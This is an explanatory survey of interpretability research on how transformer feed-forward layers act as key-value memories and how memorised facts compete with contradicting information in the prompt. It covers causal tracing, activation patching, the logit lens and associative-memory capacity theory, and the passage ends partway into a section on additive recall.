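# Memorised associations in transformer feed-forward layers and their competition with in-context information

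## What is the difference between what a language model has memorised and what its prompt tells it?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", it has two possible sources for the next word. Its training data contained many documents in which Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and training adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that define the network, to make Warsaw a likely answer. Researchers call the associations in the weights parametric knowledge. The other source is the prompt, which makes London more likely. The weights do not change while the model processes a prompt, so the mention of London can affect the output only through the vectors that the network computes during processing.

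The prompt comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). The researchers combined 248 countries with each other's capitals to make 62,992 prompts of this form. In this example, Warsaw is the memorised answer and London is the prompt answer. The open Pythia and GPT-2 models they tested gave either the memorised answer or the prompt answer at least 80% of the time.

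A prompt can conflict with a model's memory only if the weights hold an answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models and also asked for each fact without the contradictory statement. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors, so when they repeat a false author from the prompt, the prompt has not overridden a memory.

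Whether a user wants the memorised answer or the one in the prompt depends on the case. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until the final of 2026, and a model whose training data ended before that final will still name them as champions. Fouilhé and colleagues use this as an example of a fact that a sentence in the prompt should correct. Many products rely on such corrections through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and places them in the prompt. But documents can be wrong. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) describe a search engine that, in May 2024, repeated a joke from a forum thread and advised users to add glue to pizza sauce. Memorised answers are also unreliable. On Pham and Tran's set of questions, the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right 43.4% of the time and wrong 44.6% when it answered without any document.

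Larger commercial models have the same difficulty. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, gave models news questions with a passage that supported either the correct answer or an invented one, and allowed them to use both the passage and their own knowledge. On events from before its training data ended, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered correctly in 92.3% of cases when the passage was true, and gave the invented answer in 42.7% of cases when it was false. On later events, about which it had little or no stored knowledge, it gave the invented answer in 92.0% of cases when the passage was false. Stored knowledge therefore seems to give some, but far from full, protection against a false passage.

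### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which describes a browser tool for looking inside such models. Each token becomes a vector, and a stack of layers then revises that vector step by step. The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads and one feed-forward layer (the literature also calls it an MLP), and all of them add their output to the stream. With normalisation steps left out, the vector x at position i after layer l is

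x(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a is the summed output of the attention heads and m the output of the feed-forward layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of a single head as

head(i) = sum over j ≤ i of w(i, j) · x(j, l−1) · W

Here W is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. The attention weight w(i, j) determines how much position i takes from position j, and the head computes it by comparing the vectors at the two positions. The sum runs over only the current position and earlier ones.

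The feed-forward layer passes its input through two weight matrices with a non-linear function between them. Its only input is x(i, l−1) + a(i, l), the vector at its own position, so only attention heads can move information from one token to another. The feed-forward layer works on information already at its position. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the same point in a formal proposition that components communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream.

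After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix that has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and another function turns the logits into probabilities. In the Polish example, whether the model favours Warsaw or London depends on which token's column has the larger dot product with the final vector.

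In the example, the final position holds the colon after "A", and its stream starts with no information about Poland. A feed-forward layer there cannot contribute Warsaw until an attention head has brought in information about the country. A feed-forward layer at the word "Poland" can add Warsaw to the vector at that word, but a head must then carry it to the final position. A head must also carry London from the first sentence. London comes after the first "Poland", so the vector there cannot include information about it, but the vector at the second "Poland" can. Both answers therefore depend on attention to reach the final position, so the distinction between memory and prompt is not the same as the distinction between feed-forward layers and attention.

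### Two senses of in-context learning

A model's use of its prompt is usually called in-context learning, a term that covers at least two abilities. One is picking up a fact that the text states outright, as in the Polish prompt. Such a fact can contradict what the model has memorised. Another is inferring a task from examples. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then stops after "goodbye". The model has to infer from the pairs that the task is translation into French, but the French for "goodbye" must still come from its weights. Prompt and memory often work together in this way when the task is inferred.

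The confusion about the term "in-context learning" goes back to the paper that popularised it, Brown and colleagues' 2020 description of GPT-3. According to *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, that paper appears to define the term in two ways, one that includes plain instructions and one that requires worked examples. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe a spectrum that runs from repeating an item seen earlier, through resolving pronouns, to learning new tasks.

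Researchers also measure in-context learning in different ways. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared a model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th. Any use of earlier text improves that score, whether the text offers a repeated name, a stated fact or a set of examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared this score with accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples, in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two measures depended on different attention heads. Removing heads that carry a compact representation of the task greatly reduced task accuracy. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In models above a billion parameters, removing them reduced task accuracy about as little as removing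 random heads, as long as the heads of the other type remained. Induction heads mattered more for the error-based score. A finding based on one measure is therefore weak evidence about the other.

The experiments on contradictory prompts by Yu and colleagues, Fouilhé and colleagues, and Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) concern stated facts. For example, the prompts in Ortu, Jin and colleagues' *Competition of Mechanisms* first redefine the iPhone as a Google product and then ask who developed it. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, are close to this sense because they use "in-context learning" to mean picking up new associations from the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt's main results concern inferred tasks, as do experiments on which training data lead a model to use the examples in its prompt and which lead it to in-weights learning,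 where it solves the task from stored associations whatever the examples show. Lampinen and colleagues observe that most of the theory also concerns inferred tasks.

### The logit lens

Most of the evidence on what happens between prompt and answer comes from three tools. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to an intermediate vector as if the network ended there. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer 20 vector at the word "Tower" scores France highest and Paris third. Fouilhé and colleagues used the lens on prompts like the Polish one and compared the two capitals' scores at the final position after every layer. In all the model families they tested, the scores separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

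That result should be interpreted cautiously because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. The output matrix fits the last layer's vectors, and earlier layers may represent the same information in another form. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top-scoring token in more than half the layers was often the input token. They therefore developed the tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer to convert its vectors into the form used by the last layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also finds that the two lenses give different results in early layers. The top candidates are mostly common words under the tuned lens, but under the logit lens they are mostly tokens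 outside the thousand most frequent, probably because that group is by far the largest.

If the lens does not show Warsaw in the lead in the first half of a network, the information may be missing there, or present in a form the lens cannot detect. The lens also does not show whether the network uses the information. A token can score highly at layer 10 and have no influence on the answer, because later layers overwrite it.

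### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers find out what a component does by changing it. One method, ablation, removes the component's output. Suppose a model answers Warsaw to the Polish prompt, but answers London when a researcher replaces one attention head's output with zeros. That head then helped to produce Warsaw, at least on this prompt. Many experiments use the component's average output instead of zeros, because a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

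Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produced on a different prompt. Lincroft and colleagues ran a model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saved its vectors. They then ran it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it normally completes with Rome, and overwrote one vector with the saved vector from "Tower" at layer 20. The completion changed to Paris. Patching gives more control than ablation because both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the patch changes little except the landmark. For the Polish prompt, a second version with Madrid in place of London would help to trace the answer given in the prompt, while the stored association with Warsaw stayed the same in both runs.

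The result of activation patching depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with an invented network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a unit in a feed-forward layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Replacing the output of either the head or the unit with its output from a run on random words breaks the answer, so both are necessary. In the other direction, inserting the unit's correct output into the run on random words restores "Prize", but inserting only the head's does not. A researcher who ran only the second test would place the whole association in the feed-forward layer and miss the head that feeds it. The same risk arises in experiments on where a model stores its facts.

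Patching results also hold only for the prompts compared, and patching one component at a time can miss interactions. For example, the effect of replacing one head's output on the answer may change if an earlier head is also changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that single patches cannot in general determine whether this happens. They then tested for it directly in a known pair of heads in GPT-2 small, using a task that requires the model to supply the right name. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its usual size in the median run. They treat this result as exploratory, and it may not extend to prompts in which one pathway promotes Warsaw and another London.

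### Direct and indirect effects

A component has a direct effect on the answer when its own addition to the final vector raises or lowers a logit, and an indirect effect when later components process its output and change their own contributions. Since the final vector is a sum, the direct effect is easy to compute. Yu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the output matrix's columns for Warsaw and London and took the difference to find which answer the head itself promotes. This method misses indirect effects. A feed-forward layer at the word "Poland" has no direct effect on the answer, however much it adds about Warsaw, because only the vector at the final position is multiplied by the output matrix.

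Ablation measures the total effect, including indirect routes, and the two measures can disagree. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared them on factual prompts in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, and found a low correlation in all but the late layers. For most prompts and layers, ablation gave the smaller number, even though it can also disrupt everything downstream. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

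McGrath and colleagues called this self-repair, as if other components had taken over for the missing one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. They gradually weakened a signal, instead of deleting it, in four instruction-tuned models that were judging statements true or false. Of 81 later units the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to its strength, and 52 of those opposed it. This opposition was already present in the intact model and weakened as the signal did. This explanation may not cover every case of apparent repair, since the units came from a selected set and most of the evidence concerns one task. On either explanation, a model that still answers Warsaw after an ablation may have relied heavily on the component the researcher removed.

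## In what sense is a feed-forward layer a key-value memory?

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these layers work as memories. Without bias terms, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = f(x K^T) V

Here x is the vector at one token position, K and V are the layer's two weight matrices, and f is a non-linear function. In the model they studied, f was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each row of K is a key, and the row of V with the same number is its value. Row by row, the formula becomes

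FF(x) = sum over i of m(i) · v(i), where m(i) = f(x · k(i))

The dot product of the input x with the key k(i) measures how well x matches a pattern. The resulting number m(i), the memory coefficient, sets how much of the value v(i) the layer adds to the residual stream. A key and its value form a unit, which much of the literature calls a neuron.

Geva and colleagues compared this with a neural memory, an earlier network design that retrieves stored vectors by similarity:

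MN(x) = softmax(x K^T) V

The two formulas differ only in the non-linear function. A neural memory uses softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, so each weight depends on all the dot products. A ReLU layer computes each unit's coefficient independently of the others. For the input x = (1, 0.5) and the keys (2, 0) and (−1, 1), the dot products are 2 and −0.5. ReLU gives the coefficients 2 and 0, so the output is twice the first value. Softmax gives about 0.92 and 0.08, so the output is a mixture of both values. If the input doubles, the first ReLU coefficient doubles to 4, while the softmax weights shift to about 0.99 and 0.01.

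Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, had already noticed that a feed-forward layer with softmax in place of ReLU is a form of attention over fixed vectors. They removed the feed-forward layers from a transformer and gave each attention head a set of trained keys and values, alongside those it computes from the text. On enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, their model with 114 million parameters matched an earlier transformer with 209 million. Without the trained vectors it performed poorly. A single softmax covers both the text and the trained vectors, so they compete for attention weight. Performance fell when they were given separate softmaxes. A standard transformer has no softmax shared between attention and the feed-forward layer, so any competition between prompt and memory must arise in some other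 way.

### Gated layers

Llama, Gemma, Qwen and many other recent models use gated feed-forward layers, in which each unit compares the input with two vectors, g and k:

m = Swish(x · g) · (x · k)

Swish is a smooth function close to ReLU. For the same input as before, with g = (2, 0) and k = (−1, 1), Swish(2) is about 1.76 and the coefficient is 1.76 × (−0.5), or −0.88. The layer then subtracts 0.88 times the value from the residual stream, which a ReLU layer cannot do. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing the signs of both k and the value leaves the unit's behaviour unchanged. The tokens that a value favours may therefore be ones that the unit usually makes less likely.

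The output is still a sum of fixed values, but it is no longer obvious which vector is the key. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) takes the vector inside Swish as the key. *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) takes the other vector as the key and treats the gate as a factor that strengthens or weakens it.

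Gerstner and Schütze measured the angle between k and the value in 12 gated models. The two tended to point in similar directions in the early and middle layers, and in opposite directions in the last layers. Many units may therefore strengthen or weaken something that the stream already contains. This does not quite fit the word "retrieval", but a unit that detects Ireland and adds Dublin could show a similar angle, because the two concepts are related.

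### The same algebra under other descriptions

The key-value formula describes any network with two weight matrices and a non-linear function between them, even one with random weights, so the formula alone does not show that a layer has memorised anything.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, take this further, using a result known since the 1960s. Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by adding products of error signals and inputs. If a layer starts from the matrix W0 and receives the inputs x(t) and error signals e(t) during training, its output for a new input x is

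W x = W0 x + sum over t of e(t) · (x(t) · x)

Here, each training input is a key and its error signal is the value. The equation is exact and holds for any linear layer trained by gradient descent, including those in image classifiers and attention heads. Irie and colleagues add that a trained matrix can be written as a memory in other ways too. If every trained layer is a memory in this sense, calling feed-forward layers memories does not distinguish them from other trained layers.

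Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, argues that a single matrix product can also be described in two ways. Column by column, each output combines several input features, as when a network detects a circle from its edges. Row by row, each input feature retrieves a stored list of outputs, as when "Michael Jordan" retrieves basketball and Chicago. To distinguish the two cases, Beckmann proposes dividing the largest absolute weight leading to an output by the sum of all such weights. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.9, which suggests recall, and four equal weights give 0.25, which suggests combination. The test is so far only a proposal, and using it would first require separating the features that share a unit.

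Calling a feed-forward layer a memory is therefore informative only if there is evidence about what its keys and values contain.

### What Geva and colleagues found in the keys

Geva and colleagues looked for such evidence in a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each feed-forward layer, 160 in all, and computed each key's coefficient for every prefix of every sentence in the training text. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each key, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

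The annotators found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes matched at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, more patterns were semantic. One key in layer 16 responded to passages that were about television shows but had no wording in common. The researchers checked this difference with 1,600 further keys by deleting single tokens from the prefixes. Deleting the last token changed the coefficients more than deleting the first, but had a smaller effect in the upper layers.

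These results show only that the strongest inputs to a key resemble each other. A typical prefix activates between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, so an average unit must be active on roughly ten million or more of the training prefixes, of which the annotators saw 25. There was also no comparison with random keys, which matters because any direction in the vector space will select inputs that are similar in some way.

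### What they found in the values

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to each value and checked whether its top token was the word following the prefix that most strongly activated the matching key. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose, but only to 3.5%. A random guess from a vocabulary of about 270,000 words would be right 0.0004% of the time.

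The match rate is thousands of times higher than chance, so keys and values in the upper layers are clearly related. But chance is a low standard, because a few common words make up much of English text. Even where the rate is highest, more than 96% of units have no match. The near-zero rate in the lower layers is hard to interpret because the logit lens is unreliable there.

The researchers also ran 4,000 prefixes from outside the training text and compared each layer's top token with the top tokens of its individual values. In every layer, the layer's top token differed from that of every individual value in at least about 68% of cases. The output combined hundreds of units. When a value's top token did match the layer's, it was often a very common word such as "the", or the prefix was shorter than five tokens. A single unit may store a common continuation like these. Geva and colleagues'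 examples are phrases, topics and grammatical patterns, not facts such as the capital of Poland.

### Values that promote concepts

A follow-up study asked what the values contain if they do not predict a particular next word. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, started from the fact that adding m · v to the residual stream multiplies the probability of a token w by

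exp(m · (v · u(w)))

before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, where u(w) is the token's column in the output matrix. Each value therefore ranks the whole vocabulary, and its coefficient determines how strongly that ranking counts.

Annotators examined the top 30 tokens of ten values per layer in the WikiText model and in a 12-layer GPT-2. One GPT-2 value had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. In the WikiText model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to a recognisable concept, compared with a baseline of 22.7% for random vectors of similar size. In GPT-2, the shares were 37% and 16%. The difference suggests that training had put meaningful content into the values, although many of the tokens fitted no concept.

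The researchers then examined how a token gains or loses first place. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the ten strongest units in a layer gave an average score of 1.3 to a token that was about to take the lead permanently, and 0.1 to a token that was about to lose it. Leading tokens seem to lose their place mostly because the layer promotes other tokens. In the last few layers, however, some units strongly lower the leading token's score. This is consistent with McGrath and colleagues' finding that late feed-forward layers in Chinchilla 7B lower the score of the leading answer.

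They also tested the content of the values directly. They picked ten values that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their coefficients at a high number while GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though general prediction quality got somewhat worse. The values had roughly the effect that their top tokens suggested. This is causal evidence about tone and vocabulary, but claims about stored facts require separate experiments.

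### Units compared with sparse autoencoders

A single unit can respond to several unrelated patterns. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that approximates a layer's output as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. They hope that each vector will have one meaning. Ye and colleagues tested whether these vectors are easier to interpret than the layer's own units.

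In one of their tests, a language model described in words what activates a feature, then used the description to predict where the feature would be active in new text. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the feed-forward units scored 0.71 and the autoencoder's features 0.78. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.75 and 0.82. But transformers with random weights scored 0.68 and 0.66. Much of the apparent interpretability therefore does not depend on training, and the same effect may partly explain the patterns that annotators found in the WikiText model's keys.

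One of the researchers also rated 50 feed-forward units and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B without knowing which were which, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the units and 35 of the features. In the 2020 study every key had a pattern, probably partly because the standard was looser, with three similar prefixes out of 25 being enough. The two studies also used different models. The 2025 title is accurate in that the units are nearly as interpretable as the autoencoder's features, but most of both are hard to interpret.

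Ye and colleagues also kept only the ten strongest units for each token. The sum of their contributions accounted for 16% of the variance in the Gemma layer's output and 24% in the Llama layer's. As in the WikiText model, each layer's output combines contributions from many units.

### Storing many associations in one matrix

If a fact is spread over many units, examining them one at a time may miss it. The theory of linear associative memories explains how such storage can work. A single matrix W stores a set of pairs, each with an input vector e(x) and an output vector u(x), as a sum of their products:

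W = sum over x of u(x) e(x)^T

Multiplying W by the input vector of one item, z, gives

W e(z) = u(z) · (e(z) · e(z)) + sum over x ≠ z of u(x) · (e(x) · e(z))

If all vectors have length 1, the first term is the correct output. The second is interference from the other pairs. Suppose W stores only Poland with Warsaw and Portugal with Lisbon, and the vectors for the two countries have a dot product of 0.6. The input Poland then returns the vector for Warsaw plus 0.6 times the vector for Lisbon. If the vectors for the two capitals are perpendicular, Warsaw scores 1 and Lisbon 0.6, so the answer is still correct.

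Perpendicular input vectors would remove the interference, but a space with d dimensions has room for only d of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that random vectors allow far more pairs to be stored. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 typically has a magnitude around 1/√d. Each stored pair adds the product of two such numbers, about 1/d with a random sign, to the score of a wrong answer. Over N pairs this adds up to about √N/d, while the correct answer scores about 1, so errors stay rare if N is well below d². With d = 1,024 and 10,000 stored pairs, the interference is about 0.1.

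The exact condition includes logarithmic factors, and *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) summarises it as d² being much larger than N(log N)^4. The proof also assumes that every input has a different output. If many inputs share an output, as people share a birthplace, the capacity of a single matrix can drop to about d. For a feed-forward layer with m units, Nichani and colleagues proved a capacity that grows with m · d, again in proportion to the number of parameters.

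In this construction, every key-value pair is spread over all the units. A layer of the WikiText model has 4,096 units but about 4.2 million weights in each matrix, so in principle it could store many more associations than it has units. No single unit would then hold a fact, and most units might look meaningless even if the layer recalled every association perfectly. The difficulty of interpreting Gemma's units is therefore not evidence that its layers don't store associations.

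The theorems also do not show that facts have to be stored in feed-forward layers. Nichani and colleagues designed a task in which a one-layer transformer finds a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and returns the matching answer. The model can answer every question if the number of either its attention parameters or its feed-forward parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, so capacity alone does not determine where the facts are stored.

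### Attributes in the embeddings

These results assume fixed, random input vectors. In a real model, training also adjusts the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the embeddings can then store the facts, while the feed-forward layer only selects among them.

In their construction, the embedding of a person combines vectors for all of that person's attributes, such as birthplace, occupation and language. The feed-forward layer passes on the attribute the question is about. A unit can do this without storing any fact. Let a, a number between 0 and 1, be part of the code for the birthplace, and let r be 1 if the question is about birthplace and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(a + r − 1) equals a when r is 1 and 0 when r is 0. For N subjects and R relations, the embeddings need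 a dimension of only about R log N, and the feed-forward layer can be similarly narrow. The total number of parameters is about the same as before, because the embedding table now holds the facts.

To test whether training produces this solution, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. They then froze the feed-forward layer, replaced all the facts with new random ones, and set the subjects' embeddings to encode the new attributes. The model answered many of the new questions correctly without further training, which would have been impossible if the layer had memorised the old facts. The layer still had keys and values in the algebraic sense, so the formula alone cannot show what a layer stores.

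Errors made by models too small to store all their facts support the same conclusion. When embeddings were trainable, 78–84% of the errors gave another attribute of the right subject, such as an occupation instead of a birthplace. In a comparison at equal accuracy, this kind of error made up 84% of errors with trainable embeddings and 39% with frozen random ones. In these errors, the subject's attributes were available, but the layer failed to separate them.

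The evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an answer's column in the output matrix from the vector at the subject's last token. In two Llama models and Qwen3-14B, on facts the models answered correctly, the probes ranked the correct answer first in 53–55% of cases, against 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer. The probes could partly recover the answer from the embeddings, but they did much better in later layers, peaking about three quarters of the way through the network.

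Something in the intermediate layers must therefore add or clarify the attributes. This is expected for multi-token names, such as "Colosseum", because the embedding table has no single entry that could hold their attributes. One feed-forward layer could act as a memory that adds attributes, and a later one as a selector. The probes cannot show whether the early additions come from feed-forward layers, so testing this requires ablation and activation patching.

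### A model with literal lookup tables

Jaiswal and colleagues, at Apple, took another approach and trained models whose feed-forward layers can only be memories. In a MemoryLLM, every feed-forward layer receives the original embedding of the current token instead of the residual stream:

x(l+1) = x(l) + Attn(x(l)) + FF(x(0))

The output of FF then depends only on the token at that position. After training, an engineer can compute it once for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary and store the results in a table. The keys are also easier to study because the list of possible inputs is finite. Tokens with similar coefficients formed recognisable groups, such as personal names, places and punctuation marks.

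To find out what these memories contribute, Jaiswal and colleagues scaled down their output in a model with about a billion parameters. At half strength, accuracy fell from 52% to 32% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only from 70% to 68% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. They conclude that the memories matter more for recall than for reasoning. Two of the four reasoning tests weaken this comparison, because the model had little accuracy to lose on them. It started at 52% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, and at 62% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where always answering yes scores about the same. One of the recall tests, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage and depends heavily on context.

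The restriction also makes the model's predictions worse. A MemoryLLM with 737 million parameters in total had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 22.1 on web text, against 19.7 for a standard transformer of the same size. A variant in which three eighths of the feed-forward parameters process the residual stream, as they do in a standard transformer, closed most of this gap. At about a billion parameters, the variant performed nearly as well as the standard model. More than half of the feed-forward parameters could therefore work as a table indexed by single tokens, at least in models trained that way from the start.

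## How does a stored fact reach the answer, and is it stored where the tests point?

A feed-forward layer can work as a memory, and in the models that Jaiswal and colleagues trained, that is all it can do. This leaves open whether ordinary pretrained models recall facts this way. To complete "The capital of Poland is" with no false statement before it, a model must link Poland to Warsaw at some token position and in some layers. Researchers try to locate this step by corrupting the model's computation and then restoring parts of it.

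### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It compares three runs of one prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model normally completes with "Seattle":

- In the clean run, the researchers save every intermediate vector.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the model loses much of the information about what the subject is.
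- In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one vector, at one position and layer, with its saved value from the clean run.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it recovers:

IE = P(Seattle | noise, one clean vector) − P(Seattle | noise)

The researchers traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Vectors at the final position in the last layers also had large effects, which was expected, but the effect at the subject was new. In the Space Needle prompt, the vector at "Needle" cannot contain anything about the question, because the words "is in downtown" come later.

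Meng and colleagues then restored the output of one type of layer at a time at the subject's last token. Feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention layers 1.6. At the final position, attention mattered more.

Restoring a clean vector from an early layer might recover the answer only because the vector identifies the subject, which lets later layers recall the fact. To check this, Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the subject's last token but froze the later feed-forward outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this difference. The answer therefore depends on computation in the middle feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers take in the subject's identity and add its memorised properties,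 which attention later copies to the final position.

The experiment does not show whether the feed-forward layers add the attribute "Seattle" or only a clearer representation of the Space Needle that some later component maps to a city.

### Enrichment and extraction

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what these vectors contain. They used about 1,200 questions each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters), and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. In their account, the model first enriches its representation of the subject, then passes the relation to the final position, and finally extracts the answer.

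To find the order of the last two steps, they prevented the final position from attending to chosen tokens over nine adjacent layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The final position therefore takes in the relation ("is owned by") before the subject ("Beats Music"), regardless of which the sentence mentions first.

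To measure enrichment, the researchers applied the logit lens to the vector at the subject's last token, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the network to nearly 50%. For the average of the name's token embeddings, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. For the best single token in each name, it was 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J. The lens probably misses some of what the embeddings contain, but the attributes do seem to become much more prominent in later layers.

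To find which layers were responsible, the researchers then set the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token to zero for ten consecutive layers and measured the share of related tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing early feed-forward outputs lowered the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs in the same way lowered it by less than 30%. Part of the loss may be general damage, because removing ten layers' outputs gives the later layers very unusual input. But removing the attention outputs is also a large disturbance, and it lowered the share much less.

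For the last step, Geva and colleagues checked whether the model's answer was the top token in an attention layer's output at the final position. In GPT-2 XL, this was true of at least one attention layer for 68.2% of questions, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when the final position could not attend to the subject. The heads do more than copy the most prominent attribute, since the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector but first in the attention layer's output.

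Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers gave the attention layers subject vectors from early in the network, the answer ranked first up to 50% less often. But the attention heads also store some associations themselves. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head's weights, applied to the embedding of one of the subject's tokens, ranked the answer among the top ten tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these associations were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network.

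*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) still presents this account as the standard picture, with refinements. Its experiments provide evidence about the relation step in newer models, three from the Llama 3 family and one from Qwen3, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Popovič and Färber trained linear probes to distinguish five types of relation, with five examples of each. Using the outputs of the attention heads just before the answer, the probes were right about 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probes used only the part of each head's output that came from the subject's last token. Much of the information about the relation therefore seems to come from other tokens, as in the older models, although a probe cannot show that the model uses it.

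### Recall as a sum of weak contributions

In the three-step account, an attention head uses the relation to pick the right attribute from the subject's vector. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that much of this selection instead happens when many individually imprecise outputs are added together.

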